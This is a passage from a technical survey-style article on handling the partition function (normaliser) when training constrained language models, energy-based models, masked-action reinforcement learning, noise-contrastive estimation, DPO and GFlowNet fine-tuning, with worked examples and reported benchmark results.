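Lester and colleagues also trained the conditional random field with and without the rule on CoNLL 2003. The average F1 was 91.61 with the rule and 91.55 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Over 30 runs, training with the rule reached its best validation score after an average of 60.6 passes through the data, compared with 72.4 without it, a difference of about two standard errors. A conditional random field can use its pair scores to learn the rule from the data, so it resembles Model B more than Model A, and we expect the two kinds of training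 to give similar results.

### Larger networks

Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, varied the size of the network directly. Their models give an image several yes-or-no labels, with a logical rule about which combinations are possible. They used three tasks:

- MNIST, in which each image shows exactly one handwritten digit.
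- CIFAR-100, with 60,000 images, 100 narrow classes and 20 broad ones, where a crocodile must also be a reptile.
- A part of ImageNet with 271 classes in a hierarchy.

They trained networks of several sizes for up to 100 passes through the data and counted an image as correct only if every label was right. In terms of the weight w from the discussion of the semantic loss, they compared:

| Method | Weight on −log Z, beyond the raw score | Rule in decoding |
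|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | 0 | No |
| Semantic regularisation | Positive | No |
| Conditioning at inference | 0 | Yes |
| Conditioning in training and at inference | −1 | Yes |

The two methods that used the rule in decoding were clearly more accurate than the two that didn't, on all three tasks and across network sizes. Keeping log Z mostly made training faster. Its advantage over conditioning at inference was largest in the first few passes, then became much smaller, and was smaller for larger networks.

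The accuracy gap closes as networks grow, at least for these images, but the gap in probabilities may not, as the digit task shows. If exactly one of ten independent yes-or-no outputs must be "yes", dividing by the total probability of the valid outputs gives the ordinary softmax over ten classes. Constrained training is therefore the usual way to train a classifier, while constrained decoding trains ten separate detectors and picks the one with the highest probability.

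Suppose an image is so unclear that three classes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A sufficiently large network with separate detectors learns these probabilities exactly. Applying the rule then makes each class's final share proportional to its odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.60, 0.26 and 0.15. Accuracy does not suffer, because classes with higher probabilities also have higher odds and the order stays the same. But the final probabilities are wrong by 0.020 nats, and a larger network can't correct them because the error comes from training the outputs independently.

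The error shrinks when the image is clear. With true probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the valid mass is 0.96, compared with 0.47 for the unclear image. Larger networks probably approach this case on photographs with one obvious answer, but they would not on text, where many continuations are often reasonable.

Conditioning at inference has advantages that may outweigh a small loss. It only has to find the best valid output, which is often much easier than adding up the probabilities of all valid outputs. The rule can also change after training, whereas a network trained with one rule has adapted to it. On *GLUECons*, a 2023 benchmark for learning under constraints, applying the rules only at inference beat the other baselines on most tasks. The training methods it compared could not guarantee valid outputs, so they differed from constrained training with log Z.

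In a related experiment, *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) varied how much of the input a recurrent network received when assigning each word one of 1,284 grammatical tags. One version normalised its scores at every step and the other did not, and both trained on the output of an approximate search. In runs that started from self-normalised models, the version without stepwise normalisation was more accurate when the network processed the sentence only from left to right (85.5% against 83.4%), but the difference disappeared when the network had access to the whole sentence (92.6% and 92.8%). In runs that started from ordinary models, the two versions performed about the same in both cases. Neither version computed log Z for whole sequences, so the experiment supports the link between easier local decisions and smaller accuracy gaps, but it doesn't show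 how much computing log Z would improve accuracy.

### The decoder has to match the objective

So far, dividing by Z has kept the relative probabilities of the valid strings unchanged, as rejection sampling does. Rejection can be very slow, so language model systems often block forbidden tokens at each decoding step instead.

In Model A, training on the raw score gives q = 1/3. Rejection then produces aa, ab and ba with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Blocking produces them with probabilities 4/9, 2/9 and 1/3, because the first letter is b with probability 1/3 and a must follow it.

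Blocking happens to be closer to the data here, where each string has probability 1/3. For the maximum likelihood model, at q = 1/2, rejection matches the data exactly, but blocking gives the strings probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

We can also train for blocking by normalising over the permitted letters at each step. The scores of aa, ab and ba are then (1 − q)², (1 − q)q and q, because the a after a first b is certain. Over the three data strings, the log-likelihood is 3 log(1 − q) + 2 log q, which is highest at q = 2/5. The errors in nats are:

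| Training objective | q | Error with rejection | Error with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, without log Z | 1/3 | 0.057 | 0.039 |
| Normalised over whole strings | 1/2 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Normalised letter by letter with the rule | 2/5 | 0.019 | 0.023 |

Each decoder works best with a model trained on the objective that contains that decoder's normaliser. Adding log Z to the training objective makes the model worse if the system then blocks tokens during decoding, so anyone who changes the objective in an experiment also has to report how they decode.

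Model B avoids the conflict when it is fully compliant (v = 0), because it then gives bb zero probability. Blocking changes nothing, and both decoders reproduce the data. At r = u = v = 1/2, which is also a maximum likelihood solution, rejection still reproduces the data but blocking does not. This is a practical argument for the shortcut in flexible models, because the shortcut selects the solution that does not depend on the decoder.

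### Masked actions in reinforcement learning

The same choice arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its actions earn. Its policy gives each possible action a probability. Programs that play games usually mask illegal moves, and language models often sample only from their most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

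In both cases the sampler divides by Z, now the total probability of the permitted actions at that step, and draws from p(a) = m(a)/Z. The training update can then use the gradient of log p(a) or of log m(a). Updates usually weight this gradient by the advantage A(a), the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. Since log m(a) = log p(a) + log Z for every permitted action, the average update without the normaliser is:

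Σ p(a) A(a) ∇ log m(a) = Σ p(a) A(a) ∇ log p(a) + Ā ∇ log Z

Here Ā is the average advantage under the masked policy. The first term on the right is the correct gradient of the expected reward, as long as the set of permitted actions stays fixed. The second term is the bias. Training on the raw score of data is equivalent to setting every advantage to one, so the bias is the full ∇ log Z. If the baseline equals the masked policy's average reward, Ā is zero and the bias disappears, although the extra term still adds noise to individual updates.

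For example, suppose a softmax gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a mask blocks the third. The first action earns a reward of one and the second earns nothing. Since Z is 0.8, the sampler takes them with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. The average updates to the three log scores are:

| Update | First action | Second action | Blocked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the normaliser | 0.234 | −0.234 | 0 |
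| Without it, no baseline | 0.313 | −0.188 | −0.125 |
| Without it, baseline of 0.625 | 0.234 | −0.234 | 0 |

Without a baseline, some of the update goes into lowering the score of an action that the program can't take.

For text, the baseline seldom removes the bias completely. Methods such as GRPO use one baseline for a whole response, the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Partway through a response, the expected reward may be higher or lower than this average. After a promising beginning, the extra term moves more probability to the permitted tokens, and after a poor one it moves probability back to the masked tokens. These effects partly cancel across responses, but they occur in different contexts.

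Reusing samples after the policy has changed creates another problem. The update then weights each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and this ratio is wrong if it leaves out Z. Suppose the three probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The raw ratios for the two permitted actions are 1.2 and 1.0. Their average over the old sampler's choices is 1.125, but correct ratios must average one. Dividing the new probabilities by the new Z, 0.9, and the old ones by the old Z, 0.8, gives ratios of 1.07 and 0.89, which do average one. Without this correction, the second action appears as likely as before, although its share of the permitted probability has fallen.

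Small errors of this kind compound if the method multiplies the ratios over a long text. If the permitted mass rises from 0.950 to 0.951 at each of 500 tokens, the raw ratio for the whole text is too large by a factor of 1.69.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes NLPO, a method that keeps the normaliser. NLPO sets the probability of every token outside a top-p set to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. A copy of the policy determines which tokens are in the set, and NLPO updates this copy only once every fixed number of steps. The set is more stable between updates, which fits the assumption that the permitted set does not change with the parameters.

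The typed-workflow loop also leaves out this kind of normaliser. It samples from at most 40 tokens at each position but updates the model's full probabilities, and it gives every run it keeps the same positive weight. Training therefore pushes the model towards the tokens that were already most likely, as well as towards valid formats.

### Normalising over part of the vocabulary

In *LP-SFT*, a fine-tuning method by Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), the dropped term works against the rest of the objective. Fine-tuning a language model on new text raises the probability of the observed next token, often by lowering the probability of alternatives that the original model rated equally good. *LP-SFT* adds a loss to protect these alternatives. At each position, it takes the original model's ten most likely tokens, removes the observed one if it is among them, and penalises changes in the relative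 probabilities of the rest.

Let Q be the total probability that the original model gives to these alternatives, and P the total under the model in training. Wang and colleagues normalise both models over the alternatives before comparing them. They show that leaving out this step gives:

unnormalised loss = Q × normalised loss + Q log(Q/P)

The last term falls whenever P rises, so minimising it moves probability onto the alternatives. It keeps pushing P towards one rather than back to its original value Q. In a constrained language model, the corresponding push favours valid outputs, which is usually desirable. Here it opposes the main loss, which moves probability onto the observed token.

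For example, suppose the original model gives probability 1/2 to the observed token and the other 1/2 to the alternatives. If the protective loss has the same weight as the main one, training with the unnormalised version raises the observed token's probability only to 2/3. With the normalised version, that probability can approach one while the alternatives keep their relative probabilities.

Wang and colleagues report that their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, support the design. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a mixture of general, programming and mathematical text. Its average score over nine measures fell from 66.8 to 58.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 65.3 with the normalised protective loss. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, single-attempt accuracy fell from 69.5% to 51.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 64.2% with the protective loss. Ordinary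 fine-tuning has no protective loss in either form, so these figures measure the benefit of the loss as a whole.

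## Training objectives that learn, estimate or cancel the normaliser

When dropping the partition-function gradient would give the wrong distribution and computing Z takes too long, other objectives can still lead to the right distribution. They compare the training strings with strings from another source and lower the scores of the strings from that source. This requires extra sampling, which adds error.

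### Telling data from noise

Noise-contrastive estimation turns fitting into classification. For every training string, it draws ν strings from a known noise distribution g, and the model has to tell the two sources apart. With a free parameter ζ in place of Z, the probability that a string x came from the data is:

h(x) = (s(x)/ζ) / (s(x)/ζ + ν g(x))

Training maximises the sum of log h over the data strings plus the sum of log(1 − h) over the noise strings. It needs scores for only those strings.

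In the plain likelihood, a free ζ fails because training pushes it towards zero. Here a small ζ also raises h for the noise strings, which lowers log(1 − h) without limit. For Model A at q = 1/2, with one noise string per data string and noise uniform over aa, ab, ba and bb, the averages are:

| ζ | Plain log-likelihood, with ζ for Z | Noise-contrastive objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | −1.89 |
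| 0.75 | −1.10 | −1.20 |
| 5 | −3.00 | −1.93 |

The noise-contrastive objective peaks at ζ = 0.75, the true Z. If q is also free, the joint maximum is at q = 1/2 and ζ = 0.75, so the method recovers the data distribution.

The best ζ equals Z only when the model matches the data. At q = 1/3, the best ζ is 0.83, while Z is 0.89. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* explains that, for fixed parameters, choosing ζ this way is equivalent to bridge sampling, which estimates a normaliser from samples of two distributions. This method treats the training strings as samples from the model, which is true only at the end of successful training.

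In *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, Pihlaja, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) give conditions for consistency, mainly that the model is well-specified and identifiable and that the noise can produce every string that occurs in the data. They also calculate the variance in an ideal case, where the noise has the same distribution as the data and the normaliser is known. With ν noise strings per data string, the variance is 1 + 1/ν times the lowest possible, which is double the minimum for ν = 1 and 10% above it for ν = 10.

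### When every input has its own Z

A conditional model has a separate Z for each input, so a single ζ may not be enough. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove that the binary form above is consistent if some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution with the same Z for every input. For a constrained language model, a constant Z means that the valid mass is the same for every input, and full compliance is the special case where that mass is one.

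Their counterexample has two equally common inputs, two outputs and two parameters:

| | Score of output 1 | Score of output 2 | Z at the true values θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | θ₁ | θ₂ | 4 |
| Input 2 | θ₂ | θ₂ | 6 |

For input 1, output 1 should have a probability of 1/4. With uniform noise, the classifier learns one ratio of data to noise for each parameter. The pair scored θ₁ makes up 1/8 of the data and 1/4 of the noise, a ratio of 1/2. The three pairs scored θ₂ make up 7/8 of the data and 3/4 of the noise, a ratio of 7/6. The fitted odds are therefore 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 3, so output 1 gets a probability of 0.30, and more data doesn't correct this.

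The ranking form, in which the model picks out the true output y₀ from a group, avoids this error because Z(x) cancels. With K noise outputs for the same input, its objective is:

log [ (s(x, y₀)/g(y₀)) / Σ (s(x, yₖ)/g(yₖ)) ], with k running from 0 to K

In the counterexample, input 2 no longer affects the fit because its two scores are always equal, and input 1 gives the correct odds. Ma and Collins prove that the ranking form is consistent for any K of at least one, even if Z varies with the input.

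The ranking form resembles importance sampling, but its estimate of Z also includes the training string. Olmin and colleagues show that this makes the estimate of ∇ log Z unbiased once the model matches the data, whereas ordinary importance sampling stays biased for any fixed number of samples. They conclude that the noise should resemble the current model rather than the data, which earlier work had recommended.

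Another option is to give every input its own ζ. Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh tried this for language models in 2012, with a parameter for each context. Maintaining so many parameters was hard, so they set every ζ to one instead and found that this did little harm. One explanation, from Ma and Collins's theorem, is that a flexible network can absorb log Z into its scores.

Their own experiments on the Penn Treebank point the same way. They trained two-layer LSTMs of three sizes, with 1,600 noise words per training word, and also tried a penalty on (log Z)². The test perplexities were:

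| Objective | 200 units | 650 units | 1,500 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 111.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Ranking | 110.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Binary | 104.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Maximum likelihood with penalty | 105.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Ranking with penalty | 105.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Binary with penalty | 104.8 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

Without the penalty, the binary form did best at every size despite its weaker guarantee. With the penalty, the other two objectives matched or beat the binary form in most cases, so holding Z near one probably helped these models generalise from a small dataset. In an artificial problem with a log-linear model that could not absorb log Z, the binary form was inconsistent, and its error rose from 0.19 to 0.26 nats as the number of inputs grew from 100 to 400.

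The method saved a modest amount of computation in the language experiment, since 1,600 noise words are about a sixth of the vocabulary. Using fewer noise words gave somewhat higher perplexity in the smallest model (113.8 for ranking with 200 noise words). The method saves far more computation when the model scores whole strings, where the full sum is infeasible to compute.

### Residual text models

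Deng and colleagues trained their residual model of 40-token continuations with the binary form, using its fixed language model as the noise. The language model's probability cancels from the ratio of score to noise. Only exp(−E) remains, so:

h(x) = 1/(1 + exp(E(x)))

The energy network is therefore trained as a classifier to tell human continuations from generated ones. The method has no separate ζ. If the network is flexible enough, the optimum has Z = 1 for every opening text, which meets Ma and Collins's condition. Deng and colleagues still estimated Z when they evaluated the model, because training may not reach that optimum.

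The energy network could read the continuation in both directions, unlike a left-to-right language model. On news text, the fixed language model had a perplexity of 14.9. An ordinary language model with twice as many parameters reached 13.9, and the residual model, with about as many parameters in total as the larger model, reached 12.4. Annotators preferred the residual model's continuation to the larger language model's for 56% of 333 openings.

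The residual model's perplexity is an estimate from 100,000 samples. At the last token, where it can be calculated exactly, the estimate was close to the true value.

Generating text took much more computation than with an ordinary model, because Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 continuations from the fixed language model and chose one with probability proportional to exp(−E). This works only if a good continuation is among the candidates. They also warn that a poor language model makes training too easy, because the network can learn to spot obvious flaws in generated text without learning much about human text.

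These results date from 2020. The largest ordinary language model in the comparison had 408 million parameters, so the gain may not carry over to today's far stronger models. But the formula is still in use. Dai and Du use the same residual form, with a reward in place of the negative energy, to describe the policies that language models learn in reward fine-tuning.

### Replacing the logarithm with a straight line

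Noise-contrastive estimation recovers the true distribution if the model is well-specified. If the model is misspecified, the result generally depends on the noise distribution and differs from the maximum likelihood solution. The objective in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-Normalising the Likelihood* (Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues, 2025) has the same solution as maximum likelihood in both cases.

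Their method uses the fact that a logarithm never rises above its tangent lines. The tangent at the point e^b gives:

log Z ≤ b + Z/e^b − 1, with equality when b = log Z

Putting the right-hand side in place of log Z gives the self-normalised log-likelihood:

(average log s) − b − Z/e^b + 1

This objective never exceeds the true log-likelihood. For any parameters, it is highest at b = log Z, where it equals the log-likelihood. Maximising over b and the parameters together therefore gives the maximum likelihood solution and its normaliser. With ζ = e^b, the objective equals one minus Pihlaja's repair of the plain likelihood, so it too can use an unbiased estimate of Z.

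The gradient shows how the method relates to the shortcut:

(average ∇ log s) − (Z/e^b) × ∇ log Z

When b = log Z, the last term has a weight of one and the gradient equals the log-likelihood gradient. As b grows, the weight falls towards zero and the gradient approaches the shortcut's gradient. For Model A, holding b at zero gives a best q of 0.44, between the shortcut's 1/3 and the correct 1/2. Senetaire and colleagues start b at an importance-sampling estimate of log Z so that the weight begins near one.

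This objective's gradient estimates can have high variance because each sampled string is weighted by s/g, which can be enormous if g rarely produces strings that the model scores highly. Pihlaja and colleagues place this objective and noise-contrastive estimation in one family and compare their gradients. The corresponding weights in noise-contrastive estimation always lie between zero and one, which makes it much more stable.

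When a constrained language model serves as its own sampler, s/g is 0 or 1, but the gradient still contains the factor 1/e^b. At a valid mass of 0.01, that factor is 100, and a batch of eight runs contains no valid string 92% of the time. The estimate is right on average, but many updates are zero and a few are very large.

When a model takes an input x, b becomes a function b(x), which a second neural network can learn. Sander, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Learning of Energy-based Models and their Partition Function*, use a similar loss for sets and permutations, with one network for the energy and another for log Z. Sets and permutations are discrete outputs too numerous to list, so they are closer to strings than the problems Senetaire and colleagues studied.

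Senetaire and colleagues compared their objective with noise-contrastive estimation on predicting quantities, such as a steering angle or a number of cells, from images. These are the estimated log-likelihoods, averaged over five runs, with two sources of samples. One was a fixed Gaussian, and the other was a mixture that a network learned during training:

| Dataset | Noise-contrastive, Gaussian | Self-normalised, Gaussian | Noise-contrastive, learned mixture | Self-normalised, learned mixture |
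|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | −3.65 | −2.67 | −4.00 | −1.67 |
| Cell count | −3.37 | −2.70 | −3.86 | −2.80 |
| UTKFaces | −3.15 | −2.97 | −4.12 | −2.92 |
| BIWI | −11.02 | −10.86 | −12.00 | −10.01 |

The self-normalised objective did better in every comparison, although with the Gaussian the gaps on the steering angle and BIWI datasets were smaller than the variation between runs. It stopped improving at about 64 samples per update.

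The results were less favourable against models that are normalised by design. On a 21-dimensional dataset, the self-normalised model had a log-likelihood of −19.2, against −15.2 for the best alternative. On an eight-dimensional dataset, its lower and upper estimates were 5.7 and 7.7, against 10.1 for the best alternative. None of the experiments used text, so they do not show how the variance would behave with long strings.

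### The normaliser of a fixed target

Reward fine-tuning involves a partition function of a different kind. The usual aim is a high expected reward r without moving far from a reference model, where a constant β sets the penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The best possible distribution is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Leaving out this Z(x) does not drop a partition-function gradient. Z(x) depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the parameters being trained, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. The model being trained, π, is an ordinary language model, and its softmax keeps its normaliser at one.

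Its value can still matter. One way to train π is to minimise the squared gap between its log-probabilities and the target's:

[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β + log Z(x)]²

Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1. The target probability of the better answer is 0.73. Without log Z(x), the target values become 1.36 and 0.5, which no normalised model can match. If both answers are equally common in the training data, the loss is lowest when the model gives the better answer a probability of only 0.66.

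An error in log Z(x) averages out if the answers are sampled from the current model. The error adds a constant multiple of ∇ log π to the gradient, and this term averages to zero over the model's own outputs, so log Z(x) acts as a baseline and affects only the noise. If the answers are stored outputs from other models, the error affects the result.

### Cancelling it with pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Rearranging the formula for the target gives the reward in terms of the model:

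r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

DPO uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question, so log Z(x) cancels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* that the resulting loss is also the ranking form of noise-contrastive estimation with K = 1. In this view, the loss fits an auxiliary unnormalised model with the score μ(y | x) × (π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))^β, where μ is the noise distribution. The auxiliary model's normaliser depends on the parameters, and the rejected answer is used as a sample to estimate it.

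That equivalence assumes the preferred answer comes from the target and the rejected one from μ, but rejected answers in real preference datasets are often chosen by other rules. Chen and colleagues instead choose the rejected answer from several candidates, favouring those the current model scores highly. This is one step of contrastive divergence, and they report better results than earlier methods on common alignment benchmarks.

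Because Z(x) cancels, a preference pair constrains only the relative probabilities of its two answers. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4, the rejected answer 0.2 and all other answers combined 0.4. A model that gives them 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75 has a lower DPO loss than the reference model, even though it halves the probability of the preferred answer.

### Learning it for each question

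Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) learn to sample outputs with probability proportional to a reward. When researchers use them to fine-tune language models, a small network often learns log Z(x) for each question x, while the language model minimises the squared loss above.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, found that this learned normaliser tracks how often the model answers a question correctly. They replace the reference model with π_old, the model before the current update, which also generates the answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a squared loss, the best constant is an average, so the best value of log Z(x) is the average of r/β − log(π/π_old) over those answers. Multiplying by β gives:

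β log Z(x) = (accuracy of π_old on x) + β × KL(π_old ‖ π)

Each update changes the model only slightly, and the last term stayed below 0.004 throughout training, so the learned β log Z(x) is close to the accuracy.

This also means the learned value is usually far from the target's true normaliser. With β = 0.05, as in the paper's experiments, and an accuracy of one half, the learned log Z(x) is about 10 and the true value about 19.3. The network learns the average of the log weights, whereas log Z(x) is the log of the average weight, and the two agree only if the model reaches the target. Because the fresh answers come from π_old, the learned value mostly acts as a baseline for them, and the discrepancy does little harm.

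Kim and colleagues used the accuracy estimates to choose questions that the model would get right about half the time. They also replayed correct answers to questions where the estimate had been furthest off. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answers generated per step, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.1% | 37.2% | 1 |
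| Flow network, random questions | 27.1% | 36.5% | 1 |
| LILO, which tests questions first | 31.2% | 40.1% | 4 |
| Learned normaliser chooses questions | 32.1% | 40.1% | 1 |

With the larger model, estimating the accuracy for every question in the dataset took about 0.1 of the 370 seconds in each training step. The gain came from choosing and replaying questions, not from better normalisation. An ordinary flow network did better when it estimated log Z(x) from each batch of answers than when it learned log Z(x). But a batch estimate can't be used to choose questions, because it is available only after the model has generated the answers.

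### Estimating it once and freezing it

In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate Z(x) directly. Before training, they draw 24 answers per question from the reference model, average exp(r/β) over them, and keep the result fixed. They can then train on worked solutions, old answers and new ones together, using the same squared loss.

Like other sampled estimates of log Z, this one is too low on average, by an amount of order 1/N for N samples. Cheng and colleagues show that the resulting bias in the gradient is also of order 1/N. For 24 samples, with β = 1 and half the reference model's answers correct, their bound on the shortfall in log Z(x) is about 0.015.

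The bound depends strongly on β. If β = 0.05 and only 1% of the reference model's answers are correct, all 24 samples are wrong 79% of the time, and the estimate of log Z(x) is then 0 instead of about 15.4. Freezing the estimate makes the same error recur whenever the question comes up, whereas errors in fresh estimates partly cancel over training.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the full method averaged 44.6% on four mathematics benchmarks, about 2.3 points above supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Most of that gain may come from reusing more data. With only fresh answers from the current model, the method scored 41.8%, compared with 41.4% for the best standard alternative.

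### Choosing an objective for each kind of model

For a constrained language model, these objectives are usually not worth the extra work. If the model can fit the data with a valid mass near one, training on the raw score finds that fit without extra samples and favours compliance with the constraint. The self-normalised likelihood becomes worthwhile when the best fit has a valid mass noticeably below one, as for Model A. It needs a value of b for each input and enough valid samples, so it works much better when the valid mass is one half than when it is one in a million.

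Products of models need one of these objectives if the product is meant to reproduce the data, because the raw score trains each model separately and counts the evidence twice. The ranking form is a natural choice, with a frozen copy of one model as the noise. The candidates' weights then depend mainly on the other model's probabilities, which can differ by many orders of magnitude for long strings, so a few candidates may dominate. The same applies to a power of an inflexible model, but a flexible model can fit the data by ordinary training, without the power.

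A free score almost always needs a replacement for the missing gradient. The ranking form is the safest default for models with an input because it allows Z to vary. It works best with a strong language model as the noise. The binary form is a reasonable alternative if the network can absorb log Z, and it gives scores that are close to normalised. The self-normalised likelihood has higher variance and is worth using mainly when no parameter setting can match the data, the maximum likelihood fit is the goal, and a sampler close to the model is available.
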